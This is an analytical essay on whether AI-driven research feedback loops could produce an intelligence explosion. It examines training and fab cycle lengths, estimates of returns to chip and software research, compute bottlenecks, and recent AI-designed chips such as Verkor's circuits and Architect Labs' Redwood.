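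Capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, and cycles can keep getting shorter without meeting this condition. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, more than 12,000 fit into the first ten years, but their total length still grows without limit. Capability would therefore stay finite on every date, even if each cycle multiplied it by a larger factor than the last. If each cycle took half as long as the one before, their total length would be finite, and adding the same small amount of capability each time would be enough to reach infinity.

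It is almost impossible for a continuous model to produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord argues that such growth becomes the default once the loop has a delay. He adds that nobody can tell from a stretch of data which kind of growth is under way. If AI progress ran at 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the same pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. A measured *r* above 1 is therefore evidence of acceleration over the measured range, but rather weak evidence about where the acceleration ends.

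### A floor under the cycle

Suppose that in Solomonoff's example, as Ord simplifies it, no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the chips. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so chips are 16 times as fast by month 45. Without the limit, all the remaining doublings would fit into the next three months. Instead, speed doubles once every three months from then on, so growth stops accelerating and becomes steadily exponential, at sixteenfold a year.

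| Shortest possible doubling | Fastest growth | Chip speed after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (no speed-up) | 1.4-fold a year | 32 times |
| 12 months | 2-fold a year | 512 times |
| 6 months | 4-fold a year | about 66,000 times |
| 3 months | 16-fold a year | about 540 million times |
| No floor | no limit | infinite after four years |

If each cycle takes at least three months, takeoff would still be very fast. Chips alone would improve sixteenfold a year, faster than the roughly tenfold a year by which effective compute has recently grown from all sources combined. With a 12-month minimum, chips would improve only a little faster than they do under ordinary human research. In practice, the minimum cycle length therefore matters far more than whether the equations reach infinity.

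The steady exponential also depends on each cycle bringing exactly one doubling. A growing population of AI researchers might achieve two doublings in one three-month cycle and four in a later one, and growth would then keep accelerating. Ord finds a fixed proportional gain per cycle "quite plausible". In his sketch of that case, growth starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as machines shorten the cycle, settles into a much faster exponential when the cycle can't shrink further, and flattens as the technology approaches its limits.

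None of this makes self-improvement safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. The theorem alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, since it rules out only the infinity.

### How long a software cycle takes

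Davidson and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that training a leading new model from scratch, the main delay in the software loop, takes about three months, and that adjusting a model after its main training takes much less. But the research group Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and algorithms would end up ahead. If that trend continued, training runs would reach that length around 2027.

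Training runs have been getting longer, although they would need to shorten for progress to accelerate. Developers chose longer runs because using the same chips for more time is one way to put more compute into a model. They could choose shorter runs if speed became more valuable.

The training run is also only part of the cycle. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the work that comes before it, including experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. That delay need not slow the loop if the developer's own researchers are already using the new model.

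In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Davidson roughly estimates that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles if retraining is ignored, and six times if it is included. The sixth doubling goes entirely into shorter training runs, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

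That estimate assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson's simulation of a sudden start gives a much larger delay. If training runs still last 100 days when AI takes over the research, and algorithms are already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, the time to infinity rises from 5 months to 16 months, or to 10 months if runs last 30 days. A developer that prepared by shortening its runs would therefore have a faster takeoff than one that automated research unexpectedly.

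Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, likewise conclude that workarounds could let the software loop keep accelerating even though training takes months. Ord accepts the mechanism but expects training time to reach a minimum. Each step of training builds on the one before, so adding chips shortens a run only up to a point. If the minimum were a week, the loop could still repeat fifty times a year. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report how long their cycles take, which would at least show whether they are getting shorter.

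### How long a hardware cycle takes

A new chip design can go into production within weeks if it suits an existing factory, according to Davidson and colleagues. Making enough of the chips to matter takes much longer. They use Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about every 12 months, as a rough guide to the stock of chips. At that rate, a new design would need about a year to match the number of AI chips that already exist. Developers could benefit sooner in their largest training runs by giving those runs a bigger share of the new chips.

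Installing the chips adds delay. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, expects only a fraction of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems, announced for 2027, to be installed in 2028 and most of them in 2029. Regular product launches can hide this lag, because a company may release a new chip every year by having its teams work on several generations at once. But AI researchers that run on a new chip can't help design the next ones until that chip has been designed, made and installed.

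Progress further up the supply chain is slower. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns onto silicon using light of very short wavelength. Only ASML makes the machines. Its newest generation, High-NA, prints details as small as 8 nanometres, compared with 13 for ordinary EUV machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, ASML shipped the first one to Intel in December 2023 for development work. In July 2026, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* that Intel was using the technology for some layers of a mass-produced processor. Going from first delivery to partial use in production therefore took more than two and a half years, not counting the earlier research. Ord thinks that designing a successor to EUV itself would take decades.

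Making more chips also requires more EUV machines. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reported in July 2026 that customers wait over a year for one after ordering it. ASML was then cutting the time it takes to build and test a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. Building and testing take less than half of the wait, so much of the rest is presumably time in a queue. Orders had already nearly filled the production slots for 2027. After delivery, 250 engineers need six months to assemble a High-NA machine on site, according to Intel's account in Tom's Hardware.

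The time needed to build a fab varies widely. In October 2026, TSMC announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, for its 3-nanometre process, which it already runs elsewhere. According to Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, production should begin in the first half of 2028, roughly 15 to 20 months after the announcement. The same month, a veteran chip analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expected Elon Musk's proposed chip complex in Texas to take five to ten years.

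One simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reaches infinity in six years. That is enough time for about four rounds of fab-building at TSMC's pace, or at most one at the pace the analyst expects of Musk's project. Both are far from the mathematical requirement for a singularity, which is that cycles keep getting rapidly shorter.

### Which delays AI could shorten

Part of each cycle is spent waiting for physical processes. Concrete has to harden, a wafer (the disc of silicon that a fab turns into chips) has to go through its chemical treatments in order, and somebody has to move a High-NA machine that weighs 150 tonnes and fills 250 crates. Greater intelligence might lead to a process with fewer steps or a lighter machine, but each process still takes some minimum time. Anders Sandberg (2018) notes that computing power is still far from any fundamental technical limit, whereas communication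 has already reached its speed limit. Thinking can therefore speed up much more than the shipping, building and testing that depend on it.

Other delays are organisational, and ASML's recent efforts show that these can account for much of a wait. The company plans to raise its 2026 capacity of about 65 standard EUV machines by 30% for 2027, according to ASML (2026), and is looking into another 30% for 2028. Its chief executive said on the July earnings call, transcribed in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), that all of the increase would come from existing clean rooms. ASML is doing less testing, removing bottlenecks at its suppliers and moving clean-room space from research to production. Strong demand was enough to prompt these changes, and none of them needs advanced AI. However, taking space from research might slow later improvements in chip technology, even as it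 speeds up chip production now.

AI could plausibly cut the time that engineers spend on design, finding faults, choosing tests and planning construction, and capable robots could shorten the assembly of machines. But some physical processes can't be sped up, so even vast further increases in intelligence would soon barely shorten the cycle. Suppose, for illustration, that a fab needs 24 months, of which 16 go to work that AI can speed up and 8 to physical processes that it can't. Doing the first part ten times as fast would cut the total to 9.6 months, while doing it a hundred times as fast would cut it only to about 8.2.

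This partly supports the objection that today's delays are not fixed. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to respond to slow hardware progress by looking for ways to speed it up, such as new techniques for building fabs, with earlier software progress supplying the intelligence to find them. The gap between TSMC's schedule and the estimate for Musk's complex suggests that experience makes a large difference, although the Texas project is also much bigger. AI that let any builder match TSMC would therefore make many hardware cycles several times shorter. Building a fab in three months is much more speculative, because it would require new physical methods as well as better management.

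Another objection is that slow hardware hardly matters if most progress comes from software. If software progress became ten times as fast as it has been recently and compute growth stayed the same, software would add nearly five orders of magnitude a year and compute about 0.6, so hardware would supply only about 12% of the total. Doubling or halving the time it takes to build a fab would make almost no difference during that period.

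The main disagreement is over how long the period could last. The shortest cycles take seconds, as when an AI rewrites its own scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Progress would then depend on training new models, which takes months. If better training stopped producing large gains, progress would depend on new chips and new fabs. A slow component doesn't limit the rate of progress while faster ones keep producing gains, but it does once they stop.

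In that case, the first hardware gains would probably come from changes that don't require new fabs. TSMC is already converting some of its 5-nanometre capacity to the 3-nanometre process, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). ASML's finance chief told investors that the 30% increase in EUV machines for 2027 would add about 45% to the number of wafers they could process, because the newer models work faster, and that upgrades to machines already in factories would add more. New chip designs for existing production lines are another such change. AI could speed up all of these before it built any fabs, though the number of old production lines to convert and upgrade is limited.

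## What past research shows about returns in chips and in software

A short cycle leads to acceleration only if each round brings enough progress, which depends on the returns to research, *r*. In their growth model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues used values of about 5 for chips and about 1 for software. The chip figure is based on decades of records from one industry, and the software figure on a chess program, counts of published papers and a few years of data from AI companies. In both fields, researchers also got more equipment and computing power as they made progress. Nobody has yet observed the case that matters here, in which the number of researchers multiplies but little else does.

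### Dividing progress by effort

The simplest way to measure *r* is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research effort. If chips double in quality every two years while research effort doubles every ten, chips double five times for each doubling of effort, and *r* is 5. (Strictly, *r* concerns accumulated effort, but when effort has grown steadily for a long time, the accumulated total grows at the same rate.)

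This shortcut fails when the relationship between progress and effort isn't steady yet. For example, a team that never grew would have an infinite *r* by this method if it made any progress, even if each improvement took longer than the last.

Effort is also hard to define. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) give the example of chess programs, where we could count only the people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a lower base, which makes *r* look lower. Faster computers for testing ideas may also contribute to progress. If they do and we count only people, we credit people with some of the progress that came from computers, and *r* looks too high.

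### The record for chips

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors measured the research effort behind this growth. They divided the semiconductor industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number was about 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same period, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of research effort.

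The study is famous as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. This was true for chips, but the difficulty rose slowly compared with how fast chips improved. At an *r* of 5, each doubling takes only about 15% more research effort than the one before.

AI developers care less about transistor counts than about how much computation a dollar buys. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimates of *r* for that quantity, which were about 7 over the long history of computing hardware and about 5 between 2006 and 2022 for graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI. They add that both figures may be somewhat too high.

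Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom's data for the whole US economy and could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity had both grown so smoothly that 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the study's other fields, and cite earlier critics who found the Moore's Law result especially sensitive to the choice of inputs.

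For chips, though, *r* would still be about 2 even if Bloom and his co-authors missed most of the relevant research and effort really grew a thousandfold, or ten doublings. To bring *r* down to 1, effort would have to have grown about three-millionfold since 1971. So the exact figure of 5 is doubtful, but it's hard to believe that returns in chips were below 1 during this period, provided that research drove the progress.

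### Would AI get the same returns from chip research?

The figure of 5 covers everything that chip companies spend on research, including laboratories and test equipment. At least at first, AI would increase the amount of thinking but not the equipment, so Forethought lowers *r* from 5 to 3, assuming that human thought makes up 60% of the inputs. It then doubles this to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable AI as well as run more copies of it. It cuts the result to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and then somewhat further because some experts think that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. It still considers *r* to be well above 1.

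Only the starting value of 5 was measured. The cut from 5 to 3 matters a good deal, because the growth model applies the full 5 to AI labour. If the model used 3 in its condition for an explosion, AI would have to do a third of chip research, instead of a fifth, to cause one through chips alone.

Even the figure of 3 assumes that extra thinking can keep making up for missing equipment. Benjamin Jones estimates that research inputs substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one half, which implies a much tighter limit. If thinking accounts for 60% of the work and the equipment stays the same, unlimited thinking would make chip research at most 2.5 times as fast. That speed-up would happen only once, and further progress would then depend on how quickly people built more laboratories and processed more test wafers.

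The figure of 3 measures computation per dollar. Doubling it to 6 converts it into a measure of useful AI work, which also depends on how capable the AI is. We should therefore compare Forethought's final figure of about 4 only with software estimates that include gains in capability, and compare estimates of efficiency alone with the 3.

Slower progress in chips would also lower *r*. If computation per dollar began to double every four years instead of every two, while research effort kept growing at its old rate, the measured value would fall from 5 to about 2.5. The 60% correction would then reduce it to 1.5, which is still above 1, but not by much.

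### The record for software

The best-documented software case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into gains in efficiency, meaning how much less computation it needed to play equally well. They measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4. They then fitted a statistical model to the full history, allowing for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. The model gave an *r* of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.15, which is too close to 1 to settle whether the true value was above or below 1.

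The gap between 2.4 and 0.8 suggests that simple division can be unreliable, and the figure of 5 for chips was calculated the same way. Another limitation of the Stockfish data is that they measure effort in tests, which are experiments run on computers. The most careful estimate for software therefore measures returns to experiments, and we can't learn much from it about what more researchers would achieve with the same computers.

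For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
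| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Each field has only one average rate, so nobody can check whether the model fits, and the estimates depend partly on the researchers' prior assumptions. The 3.5 for logic solvers deserves particular caution. Erdil and colleagues calculated the solvers' rate of improvement by combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with another group's remark that progress in algorithms mattered at least as much as progress in hardware.

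Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research, again using the number of published authors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% ranges of about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range excludes values below 1.

Chan and colleagues calculate from these estimates that full automation would make software progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if *r* stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress. The calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. One would expect it to less than double the speed, since researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If we limit λ to 1 and keep *r* at about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years, which is still fast.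 The bigger worry is whether the estimate of *r* is right.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the estimates of returns to software research might be wrong. The estimates measure how cheaply developers can train AI, but the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on how cheaply developers can run them. Compute was also growing rapidly throughout the period, so some of the apparent returns to research may have come from the chips. Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they treat an increase in AI's capability as if it were only an increase in the number of AI systems. A very large number of mediocre researchers might never match one genius, in which case gains in capability are worth more than these estimates suggest.

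Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) tried to account for such factors and, according to Forethought, put *r* at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Among other adjustments, they raised the estimate because better software gives AI new abilities, and lowered it because compute for experiments is limited. These adjustments are judgements, and the range includes both a software feedback loop that soon fades and one that leads to explosive growth.

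In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate *r* for the leading AI companies by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and compute for experiments, which makes *r* about 1. The result depends heavily on how fast software is improving, and the published estimates they collect differ widely. One estimate, for the main training of the largest models, is 2.5-fold a year, which would give an *r* of about 0.8. Another, for all of the software, is tenfold a year, which would give 2.1.

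This calculation leaves out the compute that companies use to run their AI researchers, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If we counted this compute as research effort, measured effort would have grown faster and *r* would be lower.

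Cunningham and colleagues count staff and compute together, as Bloom's study does for chips. A software-only takeoff would multiply the staff but not the chips. If experiments account for half of the research effort, the correction that Forethought applies to chips would cut an *r* of 1 for software to 0.5.

### Do better algorithms require more chips?

This correction may be too small or too large, depending on how well more thinking can substitute for more experiments. That is the most important question in judging whether software progress alone can cause a takeoff, and the evidence on it is poor.

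Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. The more easily a company can use compute in place of researchers, the more it should shift towards compute as the relative price falls. The size of the shift therefore gives an estimate of σ, which must be above 1 for more researchers to keep making up for a shortage of chips.

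When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they estimated σ at about 2.6, which means that thinking replaces experiments easily. They then tried a version that assumes a company has to run tests at nearly the scale of the largest models to find out what works in them. They therefore counted how many such tests a company could run, dividing its research compute by the compute in its largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that a test at full scale became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. In this version σ was about zero, so extra researchers without extra tests would contribute nothing.

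If σ is that low, software alone can't cause an explosion unless ideas become *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem either. An algorithm that gets twice as much out of each chip improves the tests and the largest run by the same factor, so the company can run only as many full-scale tests as before.

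More chips would not automatically speed up software research. A company that doubled its chips and divided them in the same proportions as before would run a bigger model and bigger experiments, but not more of them. To speed up the research, it would have to limit the size of its largest runs and use the new chips for more experiments. A bigger model would still be more capable, though, because compute raises capability directly. If σ is near zero, AI progress would therefore depend on hardware much as it does today.

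The two estimates of σ can't both be right, and each has a serious weakness. If raw compute were the correct measure, adding the size of the largest runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The full-scale estimate is weakened more by its data, which consist of only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixed the number of full-scale tests that a company could run, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. A later estimate from Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. That puts the ratio of research to training compute at nine to one, where Whitfill and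 Wu assumed one to three. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but nobody has shown that it did.

Experiments also may not need to be so large. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute. They expect AI researchers to waste fewer experiments by catching bugs beforehand, choosing tests more carefully and stopping them once the result is clear. Research could also move towards methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and scaffolds.

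These are good arguments that chips would limit software progress less than the most pessimistic estimate implies, but they are weaker arguments for an explosion. If a company can learn from a model a thousandth of the size, it can run about a thousand times as many useful tests, but it gets that gain only once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain doesn't affect whether progress can keep accelerating. To affect that, AI researchers would have to learn from smaller and smaller models as the software improved.

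Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the best-known algorithmic advances help large models far more than small ones. By their estimates, as Cunningham and colleagues report them, training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some past software progress therefore had value only because compute kept growing. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help until they outran the available compute, and then do nothing until more chips arrived.

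Researchers look for the algorithms they expect to need. While compute was growing several-fold a year, they had little reason to search for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount, and no way to test methods meant for computers that didn't exist yet. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers who faced a fixed stock of chips might find different kinds of algorithms. We can't learn from the historical record how many such algorithms there are.

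Eth and Davidson put *r* for software at roughly 1 to 4 before allowing for fixed chips, and between 0.5 and 2 after. The reduction seems a fair reading of the evidence, although its size is a guess. Companies could measure it by giving some teams extra researchers and others extra compute, and comparing the results.

### How much AI speeds up research now

We can also estimate how strong the software loop is today, rather than extrapolate from the past. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They estimate that making software 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points. With *r* at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1%, which means each full point must make research about 15% more productive.

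Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models to estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, so the true figure is probably even lower. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

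The conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself is reasonable but uncertain. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and AI has become more useful for research as it has become more capable. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers in 64% of the cases Anthropic compared, up from 50% for its 2025 models. The threshold also depends on *r*. If software is improving tenfold a year, so that *r* is about 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7% a point, and the 9% would be enough to sustain the loop.

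However, AI agents doing research may run out of easy improvements sooner than people do. In an experiment published in July 2026, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents made cheap gains at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. If this is typical, more copies of today's AI, and more chips to run them on, would add less to research than the growth models assume.

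The clearest sign of faster progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The pace could double even in a loop that is still below the threshold, where each gain adds something to the next but progress would slow again if staff and compute stopped growing. AI companies were adding chips throughout this period, so METR's result doesn't show how far software could go with a fixed stock.

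### When hardware decides the outcome

Based on the evidence available in March 2025, Forethought put the chance of accelerating progress at 50% for the software loop, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. It put the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. These odds are rough judgements that leave aside regulation and other human obstacles. If the loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would accelerate would be over 80% for the first pair and over 95% for all three. Forethought's lower figures make sense because the loops could fail for the same reason. For instance, all three would weaken if additional intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

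How much hardware adds depends mostly on where *r* for software lies within its wide range. In one case that Eth and Davidson work through, AI has taken over software research, *r* is 0.7, and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year without new chips, but the sixth doubling takes more than four months and the tenth more than a year, so by then further rapid progress depends on hardware. If returns to chip research are 3, AI might need to do only just over a tenth of that research to bring the combined system above the threshold for acceleration.

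If *r* is 3 for software, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. The first five together take about ten weeks, and the fifth takes less than five days. Even a new chip design that went into production on the first day would have reached almost no data centres by the end of those ten weeks.

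## What AI does today in chip design, chip making and physical work

If software research alone can't keep progress accelerating, further acceleration depends on how much of the hardware work AI can take over. By late 2026 AI agents could design small chips with little human help, and AI had sped up the design of at least one large chip that works. AI did far less in chip factories, and robots did almost none of the work of building those factories.

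### From specification to working chip

A chip begins as a specification, which sets out what it has to do, how fast and on how much power. Architects choose its main parts and decide how data will move between them. Engineers then describe the logic in a programming language for hardware, such as Verilog, producing code known as RTL (register-transfer level). Other engineers verify the code by simulating it to find bugs, and layout specialists turn it into exact positions for every component and wire. The design phase ends with tape-out, when the team sends the finished layout to the factory, or fab. The fab prints the layout onto wafers through patterned plates called masks. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafers and connects the chips to their memory, and technicians install the packaged chips in data centres.

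According to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), taking a new chip to tape-out costs over $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. A set of masks for TSMC's 2-nanometre process costs an estimated $30 million or more, and a bug found late can mean buying another set, so verification matters even more than it does in software. The three work for Verkor, which develops AI agents for chip design, and the $400 million figure presumably describes the most ambitious chips.

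### Google's early cases

Layout was the first of these steps where AI attracted wide attention. Google's AlphaChip learned by trial and error to place the large blocks of a chip, a task called floorplanning. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce floorplans as good as or better than those of human engineers. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* describes this as a cut from months to hours, though Sequoia has invested in the company that Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded. Google has used AlphaChip in designing at least three generations of its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

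In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, disputed the result. They rebuilt the method and found that an older optimisation technique and a commercial tool generally did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the rebuilt version had not been trained on earlier chips first, used much less computing power and stopped training too soon. Google's use of AlphaChip in its TPUs is good evidence that the floorplans are worth manufacturing, but weaker evidence that they are better than those produced by the best conventional software. If they aren't better, AI has added little at this step.

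AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to improve code. The model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found and removed unnecessary bits in the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked and adopted the change for an upcoming chip. But Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, noted that software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving.

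The same system did more for Google's compute by improving software. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google could use the rule on machines it already had, but had to wait for a new generation of TPU to use the circuit change.

### Agents that write whole designs

Since then, AI agents have gone from changing one circuit to writing complete designs. In December 2025, Verkor's agents built a simple processor in 12 hours from a very precise specification. Krishna and colleagues described that version as more like a skilled and tireless implementer than a true designer. The next version, which ran on models released in April 2026, could handle tasks 80 times as large.

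In its most ambitious project, the agents had to design a circuit for TurboQuant, a method for compressing a language model's working memory that Google had published in a research paper. Over about 80 hours they chose an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and produced a layout for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture and often use to test new designs. People wrote about a page of instructions, in which they suggested where to put the circuit, set its clock speed and made the job easier by allowing the agents to leave out error handling.

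The agents caught at least one serious mistake of their own, an approximation that was too inaccurate for some inputs. Verification was still limited because few servers were available. They could run all 36 layers of the test model only on a text of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas real use can involve many thousands. Krishna and colleagues estimate that the circuit would take up only 5.7 square millimetres on one of TSMC's older processes, compared with 814 for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022.

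Agents can also redo a design easily. When Verkor's engineers asked for an encryption circuit on both an FPGA and a 7-nanometre process, the agents restructured it completely for the second version. Human engineers would find such a rewrite slow and error-prone, so they often keep a structure that is good enough. If redesign becomes easy, a team can compare many more options before choosing one, and chips could improve even if the schedule stays the same.

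*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of the field, singles out only Verkor's circuit and AlphaEvolve's TPU change as examples of language models designing parts of AI accelerators. It describes these methods as largely untested on the data paths and memory systems of real AI chips. It also cites a controlled study in which loosely organised agents could do worse than a single, carefully prompted attempt, so adding agents doesn't guarantee a better design.

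AI for chip design has little data to train on because chip companies keep their designs secret. The startup Cognichip, which launched its Artificial Chip Intelligence models in September 2026, makes much of its own training data. Its chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis, told Tom's Hardware (*Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*) that the company had over ten million training samples, some from its own designs and some synthetic. Cognichip's software proposes several architectures, writes the RTL and verifies it, and human engineers pick the version they prefer. The company promises to cut design times from months to days. Its training data may matter more than that speedup, since Forethought expected chip research to automate later than software partly because such data was scarce.

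AI agents have also started designing processor architectures, the step that seemed to need the most human judgement. In November 2026 a startup announced Frostbite, an architecture that AI agents had devised. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that in tests before manufacture it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core that executes instructions strictly in order. People chose the 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). The advantage was 3.83-fold on the other 15, so most of it held on programs that the agents had not tuned their designs on. An in-order core is a fairly weak baseline, though, because the fastest processors rearrange their instructions to avoid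 waiting.

Small teams can now reach tape-out as well. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends with consumer AI products, went from an empty code repository to tape-out in five weeks. The chip went onto a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many small designs share to split the cost. It is far less advanced than a leading AI chip, but expert teams used to take years to build a system with comparable mathematical proofs of correctness.

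### Redwood

The most complete AI-led design of an AI chip so far is Redwood, from the startup Architect Labs. It is meant to run language models in robots, drones and other devices with limited power. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and verified the chip in under two weeks from a high-level specification written by two human architects.

The company's technical paper appeared in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026). AI wrote all of the RTL, the tests, the formal proofs, and the chip's firmware and low-level programs. The tests covered at least 95% of the code and functions of every block. By the third week, a version called Redwood Nano was running a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on an FPGA, and the first RTL to move from simulation to the FPGA showed no bugs. After a change to the specification, the system could regenerate,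 retest and install the design within 48 hours, except for tests of the whole chip, where conventional design software was the bottleneck.

Architect Labs also advertises that Redwood is 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and does 3.4 times as much work per watt. Those figures are projections. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives the numbers behind them for the same small language model.

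| | Redwood on an FPGA, measured | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, measured | Redwood on an 8-nanometre process, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 12.1 | 28 | 49 |
| Power in watts | not given | 2.59 | 1.335 |

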